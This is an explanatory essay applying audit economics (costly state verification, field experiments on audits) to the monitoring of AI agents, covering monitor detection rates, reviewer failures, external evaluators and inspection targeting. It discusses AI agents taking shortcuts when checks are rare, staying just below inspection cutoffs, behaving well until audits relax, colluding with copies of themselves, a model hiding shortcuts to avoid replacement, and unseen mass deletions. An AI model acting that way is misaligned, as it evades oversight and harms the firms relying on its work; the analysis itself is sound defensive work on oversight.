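A firm can often inspect less if it first looks at what the agent reports. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend studied this problem, called costly state verification, for loans. An entrepreneur borrows money for a project and sees what it earns, but the lender must pay to find out. Under certain assumptions, the best contract is ordinary debt, in which the lender asks for a fixed payment and verifies the earnings only if the entrepreneur fails to pay.

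For example, suppose a project earns 150 in a good year and 50 in a bad one. The entrepreneur owes the lender 110, or everything the project earned if that is less. If the lender never verified anything, the entrepreneur could always claim a bad year, hand over 50 and keep 100 in good years instead of 40. If the lender verifies every default and takes everything from a liar, the entrepreneur gains nothing by lying. The lender doesn't need to check when the 110 arrives, because the debt is the same however much the project earned. If one year in five is bad and verification costs 10, the lender spends an average of 2 a year, instead of the 10 it would spend by verifying every year.

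But the lender doesn't need to verify every default. If it verifies defaults at random with probability a, a liar keeps 100 if unchecked and nothing if checked, for an average of 100 × (1 − a). An honest entrepreneur keeps 40. Lying is therefore no longer profitable once a reaches 60%, and verifying 60% of defaults instead of all of them reduces the average cost from 2 to 1.2.

*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) finds that efficient schemes for collecting money from someone of unknown wealth generally use random audits. Wealthier people are less likely to be audited, and those who are audited get some money back.

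The refund makes lying less attractive without making honesty more expensive. Suppose the lender wants 30 in a bad year. If the entrepreneur pays exactly 30, a liar who escapes an audit keeps 120, and the lender has to audit two thirds of defaults to deter lying. The lender could instead collect 50 and return 33 if an audit confirms the bad year. If the lender audits 60% of defaults, an honest entrepreneur still pays about 30 on average, but a liar who escapes keeps only 100, so auditing 60% is enough.

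Mookherjee and Png (1989) reach a similar conclusion about taxes and insurance in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*. They find that, in very general circumstances, a tax authority should audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers it finds truthful.

For an AI agent, the report that deserves suspicion is usually "task complete". An agent that admits it could not read the bills has given up the gain from pretending, so the firm can check such admissions less often, as long as they don't become an easy way to avoid work. Rewards can also help when the penalty is too small. With L at 0.1, no audit rate deterred the shortcut. If every task that passes an inspection earns a bonus equal to g, the condition becomes:

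a × (d × (g + L) + (d − f) × bonus) ≥ g

An audit rate of 53% is then enough. The bonus works because the agent forfeits it when an inspection catches a shortcut.

### Certain audits of Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested whether a higher audit rate reduces theft. The experiment covered 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically around $8,800 per village. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly selected subdistricts containing 283 of the villages and told those villages, before construction began, that auditors would definitely check their project and read out the results at a public meeting. To show that the promise was real, the auditors visited one village in each selected subdistrict during construction.

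After construction, engineers dug ten holes in each road to measure how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the resulting estimate of the true cost with what the village said it had spent. He also built four short test roads to find out how much material normally disappears during construction.

In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. If audits had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. When Olken included side projects such as culverts, the estimated effect was 9.1 percentage points, and the corresponding probability was 3%. Comparing only villages in similar areas reduced the estimate for roads alone from 8.5 to 4.8 points, partly because this method effectively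 dropped about a quarter of the groups. The estimate that included side projects barely changed, at 9.0 points.

The engineers finished measuring before the final round of audits, and the villages that had received an early visit did no better than the rest. So the threat of an audit seems to explain the improvement, as the inspection game would predict.

Yet nearly a fifth of the money was still missing even when an audit was certain, probably because officials could still escape punishment. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly faulty paperwork that could not prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. In the model's terms, a was 100%, but d and L were often low. In audited villages where the head faced an election within two years and had more to lose, only about 6% of spending was missing. Officials in audited villages also gave more project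 jobs to relatives, which the auditors did not check.

### Hidden call-backs at call centres

Olken compared rare audits with certain ones, so his experiment doesn't show how people respond to lower rates of random checking. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, studied lower rates, including zero, at a company that raised money for charities by telephone. Its callers' pay rose with each pledge, so they could profit by inventing them. The company phoned a random share of the donors back and deducted disputed pledges from the callers' pay. Each call-back cost as much as the original call, and the company had cut the rate of call-backs from 25% to 10% over 60 weeks.

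In June 1994 the company began a 14-week experiment. At four of its 16 call centres it raised the real call-back rate to 25% but told callers and their supervisors about only some of the results. Callers knew that the company checked pledges but had to guess the rate from the deductions, so it seemed much lower to them than it was. Neither they nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. The company could therefore measure cheating even among callers who thought nobody was checking.

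When the visible rate fell to zero, the ratio of suspicious pledges to confirmed ones rose by about three percentage points in the following week, compared with an average of two. Changes between other rates had smaller but measurable effects. Callers also responded to whether the company happened to mention their own suspicious pledges. Each one it kept quiet about in the first week was associated with 1.27 suspicious pledges by the same caller in the second. Over the whole experiment, the figure was about 0.5.

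Many callers did not respond. At the call centre where the visible rate first dropped to zero, only 16 of the 39 callers in the researchers' survey made more suspicious pledges the next week. The typical caller made almost none in any week. Callers who liked the company also responded less when a suspicious pledge went unreported. They made 0.89 suspicious pledges the following week, compared with 1.60 for the others.

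The experiment supports the model's prediction about the audit rate better than its prediction about the penalty. Each unreported pledge was followed by 1.31 more among callers who thought they would struggle to find an equivalent job, and by 0.73 more among the rest. The model predicts that the first group would be more careful, because they had more to lose from dismissal. Nagin and colleagues speculate that poor impulse control made some callers both more likely to cheat and less able to find other work. Olken's result for village heads facing election is consistent with the model's prediction, so the evidence on penalties is mixed.

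When a firm audits a workforce of people less often, cheating rises moderately, because people have different motives and only some take advantage of the change. The rise may be sharper if the firm's agents are all copies of one model. If one copy takes a shortcut when checks become rare, the others may do the same under similar instructions.

### What an AI agent has to lose

The callers could lose pay or their jobs. It is less clear what L means for an AI agent. It might be an update to the model in training, a loss of permissions, or replacement by another model.

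A training update fits the formula most easily. When an inspection catches a shortcut, the developer gives it a low reward, and the training method adjusts the model to make that behaviour less likely. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentivized" only in this sense and does not assume that the model thinks about rewards. The inequality still applies, because if inspections are too rare, shortcuts earn more reward on average than honest work and training strengthens them. The developer can also make L as large as it likes, since L is only a number in the training program.

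But a firm that uses a finished model cannot update it, so catching a shortcut changes the model's future behaviour only if the developer receives the trace and trains on it. A rare, heavy penalty may also fail in training. It can deter people who have only read about it, but a model in training learns mainly from the penalties it receives. With L at 99 and an audit rate of 1.1%, inspections catch one shortcut in a hundred and training rewards the other 99. A model that takes 50 shortcuts during training has a 61% chance of never receiving the penalty. And since the developer can only penalise shortcuts that inspectors recognise, the model may learn to take the ones they miss.

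Any firm that catches an agent taking a shortcut can restrict its permissions, for example by cutting off its internet access or requiring a person to approve each command. This deters the agent only if it expects the restriction and acts to avoid it. Many agents start each task with no memory of the last one, so the copy that loses access may know nothing about the shortcut. An agent might still respond to a warning in its instructions, because it learned from text in which people respond to warnings, but the firm would have to test how reliably it does so. Restrictions are more certain to limit damage, since an agent without internet access cannot send data to a stranger. They also make the agent less useful, so the firm may be tempted not to carry out its threat.

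Replacing a model resembles dismissing a worker. The threat could deter a model only if the model preferred to stay in use, and that preference would also give it a reason to hide shortcuts it had already taken. The threat also isn't very believable. If all the firm's agents run on one model, replacing it means replacing the whole workforce, and few firms would do that over one bad task in a thousand.

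Both threats make more sense when aimed at the developer. At $2.39 a task, a customer running 10,000 tasks a day spends about $8.7 million a year, and the risk of losing that customer gives the developer a good reason to train its models better. But the developer will respond slowly, and only if the customer can recognize bad work and switch to another provider. Of the three penalties, only the training update can change a model directly, whether or not the model wants anything.

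### Training a solver with an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues built an inspection game into training. One model, the solver, answers questions. Another, the auditor, decides whether to check each answer. The solver gets some extra benefit from a plausible but wrong answer, and each model learns from its own rewards. In the simplest version, where an audit always reaches the right verdict, the equilibrium is:

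share of good answers = (auditor's reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

audit rate = solver's extra benefit from a bad answer ÷ (solver's reward for passing − its reward when caught)

These two balances are the same as those in the firm's inspection game, written in different notation. Suppose the auditor earns 1 for a catch, loses 0.1 for each audit and loses a further 0.5 for a false alarm. The share of good answers is then 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 60%. A heavier penalty for the solver lowers the audit rate but does not change this share. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 3 increases the share to 83%.

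Two models in training may not settle at this point. When the solver improves, the auditor learns to check less, and the solver can then get worse again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had a third program, the controller, change the rewards during training. It chose among eight sets of rewards and favoured those that had recently produced the best results. The possible results, ranked from best to worst, were a correct answer that the auditor left alone, a wrong answer that it caught, declining to answer, a false alarm, and a wrong answer that the auditor missed.

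The solver and the auditor both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a small model for writing code. For each problem, the solver either wrote a program or declined. The auditor read the program and either accepted it or wrote one test meant to make it fail. Any wrong program the solver submitted counted as a hallucination, whether or not the auditor caught it.

The experiment compared the controller with three baselines. One trained the solver alone, one trained both models with a simple reward for correctness, and one used a more detailed set of rewards that never changed.

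| Training method | Hallucinations on problems held back from training |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, simple fixed reward | 60.8% |
| Both models, detailed fixed rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, rewards set by the controller | 28.6% |

The controller's result is 52% below the best baseline's. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding test, the solver hallucinated on 56.75%, which is 32% less often than the version with the simple fixed reward (84%).

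Adding an auditor made almost no difference until the rewards could change. That fits the argument for adjusting rewards, but each method had only one training run, so part of the gap could be luck. The experiment also compared reward schemes, not audit rates, so it does not test whether checking more often deters bad work as much as the formula predicts. Finally, coding problems come with tests that show whether an answer is right, while most of an agent's work has no such tests.

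Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. The solver trained with the controller was right more often when it attempted a problem. But on LiveCodeBench it declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained with the simple fixed reward, and it scored below the untrained model on the researchers' measure of value. How much this matters depends on the cost of a wrong answer. At the invented firm, an uncaught bad task does $5,000 of harm, while a freelancer could redo a declined task for about $25.

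## Whether the inspector can be relied on

The invented firm assumes that its inspectors recognise 90% of the bad tasks they open. With a penalty nine times the gain from a shortcut, auditing 11% of tasks is then enough to deter shortcuts. If inspectors really recognise only 30%, the firm would have to inspect a third of all tasks to deter them. Its inspectors would also report fewer faults than they should, and the firm might mistake this for good work. The firm therefore has to measure d and f before it decides how much inspection to buy.

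### Measuring detection power

The most direct method is to plant faults. An evaluator takes a good task, puts an invented figure in its spreadsheet or removes a permission check from its code, and adds the task to the inspectors' queue. The share of planted faults that inspectors catch estimates d, and the share of untouched good tasks that they flag estimates f. If they catch all 29 planted faults, the firm can rule out a d below 90% with 95% confidence, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. If they catch 45 of 50, d could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

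Planting bad tasks is cheap because the firm makes them itself. If one task in a thousand is bad, inspectors would have to open about 29,000 ordinary tasks to come across 29 real faults, which would cost $580,000. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a similar prototype test, which measures how well monitors catch agents doing side tasks. METR suggests that such measurements could help developers decide how much and what kind of monitoring an agent needs.

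Planting tests inspectors only on faults someone thought of. Inspectors may also learn to recognise the planted faults, especially if one person writes them all the same way. In either case, the measured d is higher than the d for real faults.

A second method is to have two inspectors examine the same work separately. Suppose one finds 18 bad tasks, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The first inspector found 12 of the second's 15, which puts the first inspector's d at about 80%. The estimated total number of bad tasks is 18 × 15 ÷ 12, or 22.5. The two inspectors found 21 different bad tasks between them, so they seem to have missed only one or two. But these estimates assume that the inspectors miss faults independently. If another 20 tasks contain a fault that neither can recognise, the two lists would be the same, but the first inspector's d would be about 42%.

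The firm can also have people read a random share of the work its monitor did not flag. The monitor flags about 129 tasks a day, nine of them bad, and leaves about 9,871. If people read 3,000 of these, at a cost of $60,000, and find nothing wrong, the 3/n rule still allows for about ten missed tasks. The monitor's d could then be as low as 9 ÷ 19, or 47%. This method uses real faults, including kinds nobody expected, but it needs a very large sample when faults are rare. It also counts faulty work as good if the reader can't recognise the fault.

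The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate because people already check the flagged tasks. If they reject 120 of the 129 flags, f is 120 ÷ 9,990, or 1.2%. But if some of those 120 flags were correct, the firm overestimates f and underestimates d.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their monitors

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines how developers test the monitors that read stored traces of agents working inside the company. GovAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both construct synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned AI might take, and check whether the monitors flag them. As far as GovAI knows, no other developer has published anything about this kind of monitoring.

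Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flags get past the later filters to a human reviewer. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the next filter passes on half of those flags, and reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they receive. The whole process then catches 36% of attacks (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8). At the invented firm, this would reduce the harm prevented each day from $45,000 to $18,000. This kind of loss actually occurred with Mythos Preview's two mass deletions, which its monitor flagged but no person saw.

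OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. If there were 100 incidents and employees noticed only the ten most obvious, a monitor could catch those ten and only 40 of the other 90. It would flag everything the employees flagged, but its detection rate, d, would be 50%.

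GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures: the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. Multiplying the second figure by the third gives d for the whole process. The delay matters because catching a deletion a week later may not prevent any harm. GovAI also recommends making synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks that developers fear, since otherwise the second and third figures are uninformative. This resemblance is hard to confirm when OpenAI and Anthropic have so few real attacks for comparison.

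### How far to trust a detector's label

Researchers who plant a fault in a task know what went wrong, but someone still has to work out how the agent responded. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested how well automatic detectors do this. Eight models solved school mathematics problems with a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. The researchers recorded the true and false results of every call, so they knew which errors each agent had encountered.

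One of the researchers' detectors counted a model as verifying its work when it repeated an earlier calculation. In one trace, the calculator gave 2 × 3 as 5, and Claude Opus 4.8 simply continued with 6. The final answer was right, but the detector recorded no check. Depending on the model, such quiet corrections followed between 10% and 85% of the errors whose outcome the researchers could determine. The detector also wrongly recorded checks when models were stuck in a loop.

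A human reviewer agreed with the verification label on 67 of 81 traces, or 83%. But the reviewer had found real verification in only six of them, so a detector that always answered "no" would have agreed on 93%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement is (0.83 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or 0.29, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The reviewer confirmed a check in only four of the 16 traces where the detector reported one.

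People found verification hard to judge too. Two annotators labelled 40 random traces without seeing the automatic labels, and the kappa between them was also 0.29. The original reviewer could see the automatic labels and, for most traces, confirmed all of them in one step, which probably made the detectors look better. A firm that inspects work twice should therefore hide the first verdict from the second inspector.

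The detector for quiet corrections did somewhat better. When it flagged one, it was right 75% to 87% of the time, but it caught only 50% to 71% of them, and the share it caught is d in the firm's terms.

An improvement to a detector can also be mistaken for a change in the agents. After the first review, Adeniji and colleagues revised their rule for deciding whether an agent used a wrong value. On the same traces from the model Nemotron 3 Ultra, undecided cases fell from 56 of 155 to six. If the firm updates its monitor and the number of flags changes, it should run both versions on the same stored traces before drawing conclusions about its agents.

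A second experiment suggests that results from easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones. Agents answered chemistry questions using molecular energies from a database, which sometimes returned wrong values. They used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases where the researchers could tell. They also used 63% of the calculator's wrong results, compared with 11% in the arithmetic tasks, though the errors differed in size. These agents were doing the work rather than inspecting it, but a monitor has the same difficulty with figures it cannot recompute. The firm should therefore plant faults in its hardest tasks as well as its easiest.

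### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An inspector who can recognise a fault may still have a reason not to report it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. That was usually less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors probably took no measurements.

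The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They assigned about half of the plants to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
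- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The engineers also took readings at some of the other plants, whose auditors did not know about these checks. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

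Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%. Assuming that auditors rarely invented violations, Duflo and colleagues' figures imply that they reported about 35% of excessive readings under the old system and about 86% under the new one. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two systems, so it did not come from better auditors joining the new system.

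More honest audits also reduced average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The inspection game predicts this deterrence when d rises.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants in the new system received all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, and without repeat checks a plant could secretly pay for a favourable report. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

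A department that picks the reviewers for its own agents is in a similar position to the plants. The firm could assign reviewers at random, pay them the same whatever they find, and have someone outside the department repeat a fifth of the inspections. The firm already spends $22,200 a day on 1,111 inspections, and the repeats would add about $4,400 a day.

### Reviewers who dismiss correct flags

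Inspectors can let faults through without being paid to. In its August 2026 account, Anthropic reports that its reviewers dismissed correct flags on training environments as false alarms. It does not say why, and nothing in the account suggests they profited. But they had a growing backlog, and dismissing a flag was probably quicker than confirming it and getting the environment repaired.

Frequent false alarms also tempt reviewers to dismiss flags out of habit. At the invented firm, 120 of the monitor's 129 daily flags are wrong, so a reviewer who rejected every flag would be right 93% of the time but would catch no faults. Paying reviewers for speed or overall accuracy rewards such dismissals. The firm could instead mix planted faults into the flagged tasks and pay reviewers partly for catching them, much as the auditors in Gujarat earned more for readings that matched the engineers'. It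 could also have someone reread a fifth of the dismissed flags for about $480 a day.

Anthropic's remedy is to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make the flags more precise. The owners know the environments best, but they may also want to keep them in use, so their advice is a poor substitute for an independent second reading.

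### Monitors that share the agent's faults

An AI monitor isn't paid, but it may have the same weaknesses as the agent it checks. If both come from the same model family, the monitor may accept the agent's mistakes as correct. A model that was deliberately working against its developer might also avoid reporting a copy of itself.

OpenAI accepts that this kind of collusion is a concern and says developers should measure it. It still prefers its most powerful models as monitors, partly because most of the misbehaviour it sees is excessive eagerness to complete a task. To reduce the risk of collusion, several monitors, including older models, read each trace.

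How much a second monitor helps depends on whether it misses different faults from the first. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of faults and an older one catches 70%. If they miss faults independently, both miss only 3%. If the older monitor misses everything the newer one does, 10% still get through. The older monitor adds false alarms in either case. A developer can find out which case is closer by running both monitors on the same planted faults and counting how many both miss.

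Buying a monitor from another company may not be enough. In Adeniji and colleagues' chemistry experiment, the five models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral, and each used at least 92% of the wrong database values. A second source for the values would have helped more than a different model. A monitor that can open the original bills may catch invented figures that several monitors reading only the trace would miss.

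### Evaluators from outside the company

A developer that tests its own monitors benefits from a good result, so outsiders have reason to want their own evidence. METR had provided some before the new arrangements. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. METR also ran a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought.

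Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work on Anthropic's premises with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto its conclusions.

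OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four organisations, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation gets the access that OpenAI thinks its assessment needs. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, with access similar to an employee's | Its risk assessments, with any redactions Anthropic requires |
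| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including what existing monitors may have missed | Its findings, under OpenAI's general rules |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Its findings on the scope and quality of those tests |
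| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some lessons, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms in more detail. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

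Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

Redactions can matter even when the evaluator is free to state its conclusion. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR read the private version of Anthropic's report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Outside access corrected a misleading impression, but Brinsa complains that the public still could not see most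 of the evidence.

An evaluator's reliability may also depend on who chooses it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only the authority Anthropic allows it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

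The Gujarat experiment helps to separate these objections. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and tokens to run their models. METR therefore lacks the Gujarat auditors' most obvious motive for leniency. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and decide whether to invite them back, whereas plants in the experiment's new system had to accept the auditor they were assigned. And no one routinely repeats a random share of the evaluators' work.

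Six people also cannot reread hundreds of millions of transcripts, but they can plant faults that the developer has not seen, follow them through every filter to the human reviewers, and publish how many are caught. If they planted 299 faults and all were caught, they could rule out a d below 99% for faults of that kind. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors, which could provide the figures that GovAI wants. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings do not influence the developer's decisions.

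## Choosing which work to inspect

The firm can use planted faults and second readings to estimate how often an inspector recognises a bad task, but it still has to decide which tasks to inspect. At the average bad-task rate of 0.1%, a $20 inspection prevents only $4.50 of harm on average, but the risk varies between tasks. An agent that edits payment records can do more damage than one that reformats slides.

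### The cutoff

Suppose the firm estimates a separate risk, qᵢ, for each task. Inspecting the task costs c and prevents qᵢ × d × h of harm on average, so the inspection pays for itself if:

qᵢ > c ÷ (d × h) = 20 ÷ (0.9 × 5,000) = 0.44%

The cutoff falls as the potential harm rises. It is 22% for a task that could do $100 of harm and 0.044% for one that could do $50,000.

The cutoff also falls with the price of inspection. The monitor costs 34 cents a task, including follow-up checks, which puts its cutoff at a 0.008% chance that a task is bad. The average task is riskier than that, so the monitor should read every task. Human inspection is clearly worthwhile for the tasks the monitor flags, since 7% of them are bad, but not for the rest, since only about 0.01% of those are bad.

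The 0.44% cutoff is also the share of shortcuts in the inspection game without commitment. Shortcuts in that game settle at the rate where one more inspection is worth exactly what it costs, and the cutoff is the same break-even point for a single task.

The cutoff is therefore a poor defence against deliberate shortcuts. The firm would never inspect an agent that kept its shortcuts just below 0.44% of every kind of task, and those shortcuts would cost the firm about $220,000 a day. The rule works better for honest mistakes, which are equally common whether or not anyone inspects the work. To deter shortcuts, the firm has to commit to inspecting some work that falls below the cutoff.

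The rule also assumes that the firm can buy as many inspections as it wants. In AI control, the study of supervising agents that may be working against their overseers, the budget for human audits is fixed. A firm with a fixed budget can inspect its tasks in order of expected harm, starting with the highest, and stop when the budget runs out, even if the next task is above the cutoff.

### Five ways to choose

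Suppose 500 of the day's 10,000 tasks are sensitive because they change payment records or access permissions. Six of the ten bad tasks are among these 500, and four are among the other 9,500. The firm has about $4,000 a day, enough for 200 human inspections.

| Design | How the firm chooses | Bad tasks caught per day | What it learns little or nothing about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate random | 2% of all tasks | 0.2 | The sensitive tasks, since it opens only about ten |
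| Stratified | 100 random sensitive tasks and 100 random others | 1.1 | Rare faults among the 9,500 others |
| Ranked by risk | The 200 tasks with the highest risk scores | 3.6 | The other 9,800 tasks |
| Triggered by a monitor | The 129 tasks that the monitor flags | 8.1 | Faults that the monitor misses |
| Adaptive | 2% of all tasks, but every task for a while after finding a fault | 0.2 | Rare faults, since it seldom finds one to react to |

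The ranking figure assumes that the 200 highest-scoring tasks include four of the bad ones, and the monitor figure assumes that people recognise 90% of the bad tasks it flags. On these assumptions, random inspection prevents $900 of harm a day, ranking prevents $18,000, and the monitor prevents about $40,500 for a total cost of $3,580. The monitor does best because it reads everything, but its lead would shrink quickly if its real d were much lower than 0.9.

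The adaptive design looks poor here because the example shows an ordinary day. Factories use it to deal with bad ones. In a plan that the engineer Harold Dodge published in 1943, inspectors check every item until they have seen a set number of good ones in a row. They then check a small random share, and go back to checking everything when they find a fault. If r is the reduced rate and m is the required run of clean items:

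average share inspected = r ÷ (r + (1 − r) × (1 − qd)ᵐ)

The table applies this to the firm, with r at 2% and d at 0.9.

| Bad-task rate | Share inspected, with a required run of 100 | Share inspected, with a required run of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 65% |
| 5% | 67% | Nearly 100% |

When 1% of tasks are bad, every inspection is worth its price, but inspectors who cut back after only 100 clean tasks in a row do so too soon. Requiring 500 clean tasks in a row fixes most of this problem and costs about $1,800 a day more when the work is good.

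Adaptive checks are less suited to an agent that takes shortcuts deliberately, because it can behave well until the firm checks less often. The prospect of heavier checking does add to the penalty for getting caught, though. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) bases an agent's audit rate, along with other conditions such as its computing budget and permissions, on its verified record. In a simulation, these conditions together reduced the rate of gaming from 33% to 12%. But the simulated agents were designed to respond to incentives, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of the audit rate. When Su tested real language models, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on their success rate.

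### What targeting gains

The best field evidence for targeting comes from pollution inspections in India. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants chosen at random rather than by the regulator.

Doubling inspections improved compliance only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose. To separate the effect of more inspections from the regulator's loss of discretion, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that sees a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's key values.

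According to the model, the regulator targets its inspections aggressively. Half of the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to pollute most may get ten. Inspections that the regulator assigns reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model as well as the experiment. The regulator chose its targets with poor information about plants' pollution, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

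The invented firm's equivalent of the regulator's signal might be a list of agents that have failed before or of tasks that touch sensitive files. Even a crude list could help a lot if the risk is concentrated, as it is in the 500 sensitive tasks, but targeting would gain nothing if all tasks were equally risky.

### Why some inspections should be random

If a firm trains its risk score only on inspected work, the score won't reflect faults in the rest. Suppose the score rates routine reports as safe. Nobody inspects them, so nobody records any faults in them, and the next version of the score rates them as safe again. This can continue even if the reports have become the most dangerous work in the firm.

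For example, an update might cause agents to misread dates in 1% of the 9,500 ordinary tasks. That would produce 95 bad tasks and $475,000 of harm a day. If neither the risk score nor the monitor detects the fault, inspectors who use them to choose tasks will never see it. With 20 random inspections a day, the firm has a 17% chance of finding the fault on any given day and a 95% chance of finding it within 17 days. With 200, it has an 84% chance of finding it on the first day.

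Inspecting a randomly chosen task that the monitor has not flagged costs $20 and prevents about 45 cents of harm on average. The other $19.55 pays for information about whether the risk estimates are still right.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has long paid for separate audits to get this information. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the agency's two kinds of audit. Operational audits target returns that probably understate the tax owed, and usually examine specific issues. Research audits examine a stratified random sample of returns almost line by line. The IRS uses the research audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a risk score for choosing operational audits. Because it does not train that score on the operational audits, it avoids the circularity in the invented firm's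 score.

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They replayed the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as if these were the whole population. Each year a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. They ran each method on 20 subsets of the data.

| How the program chose audits | Extra tax found | Average error in estimated underpayment | Spread of the estimates (standard deviation) | Audits that found less than $200 |
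|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted, with a random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Same audits, but estimating from the random share alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Random, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

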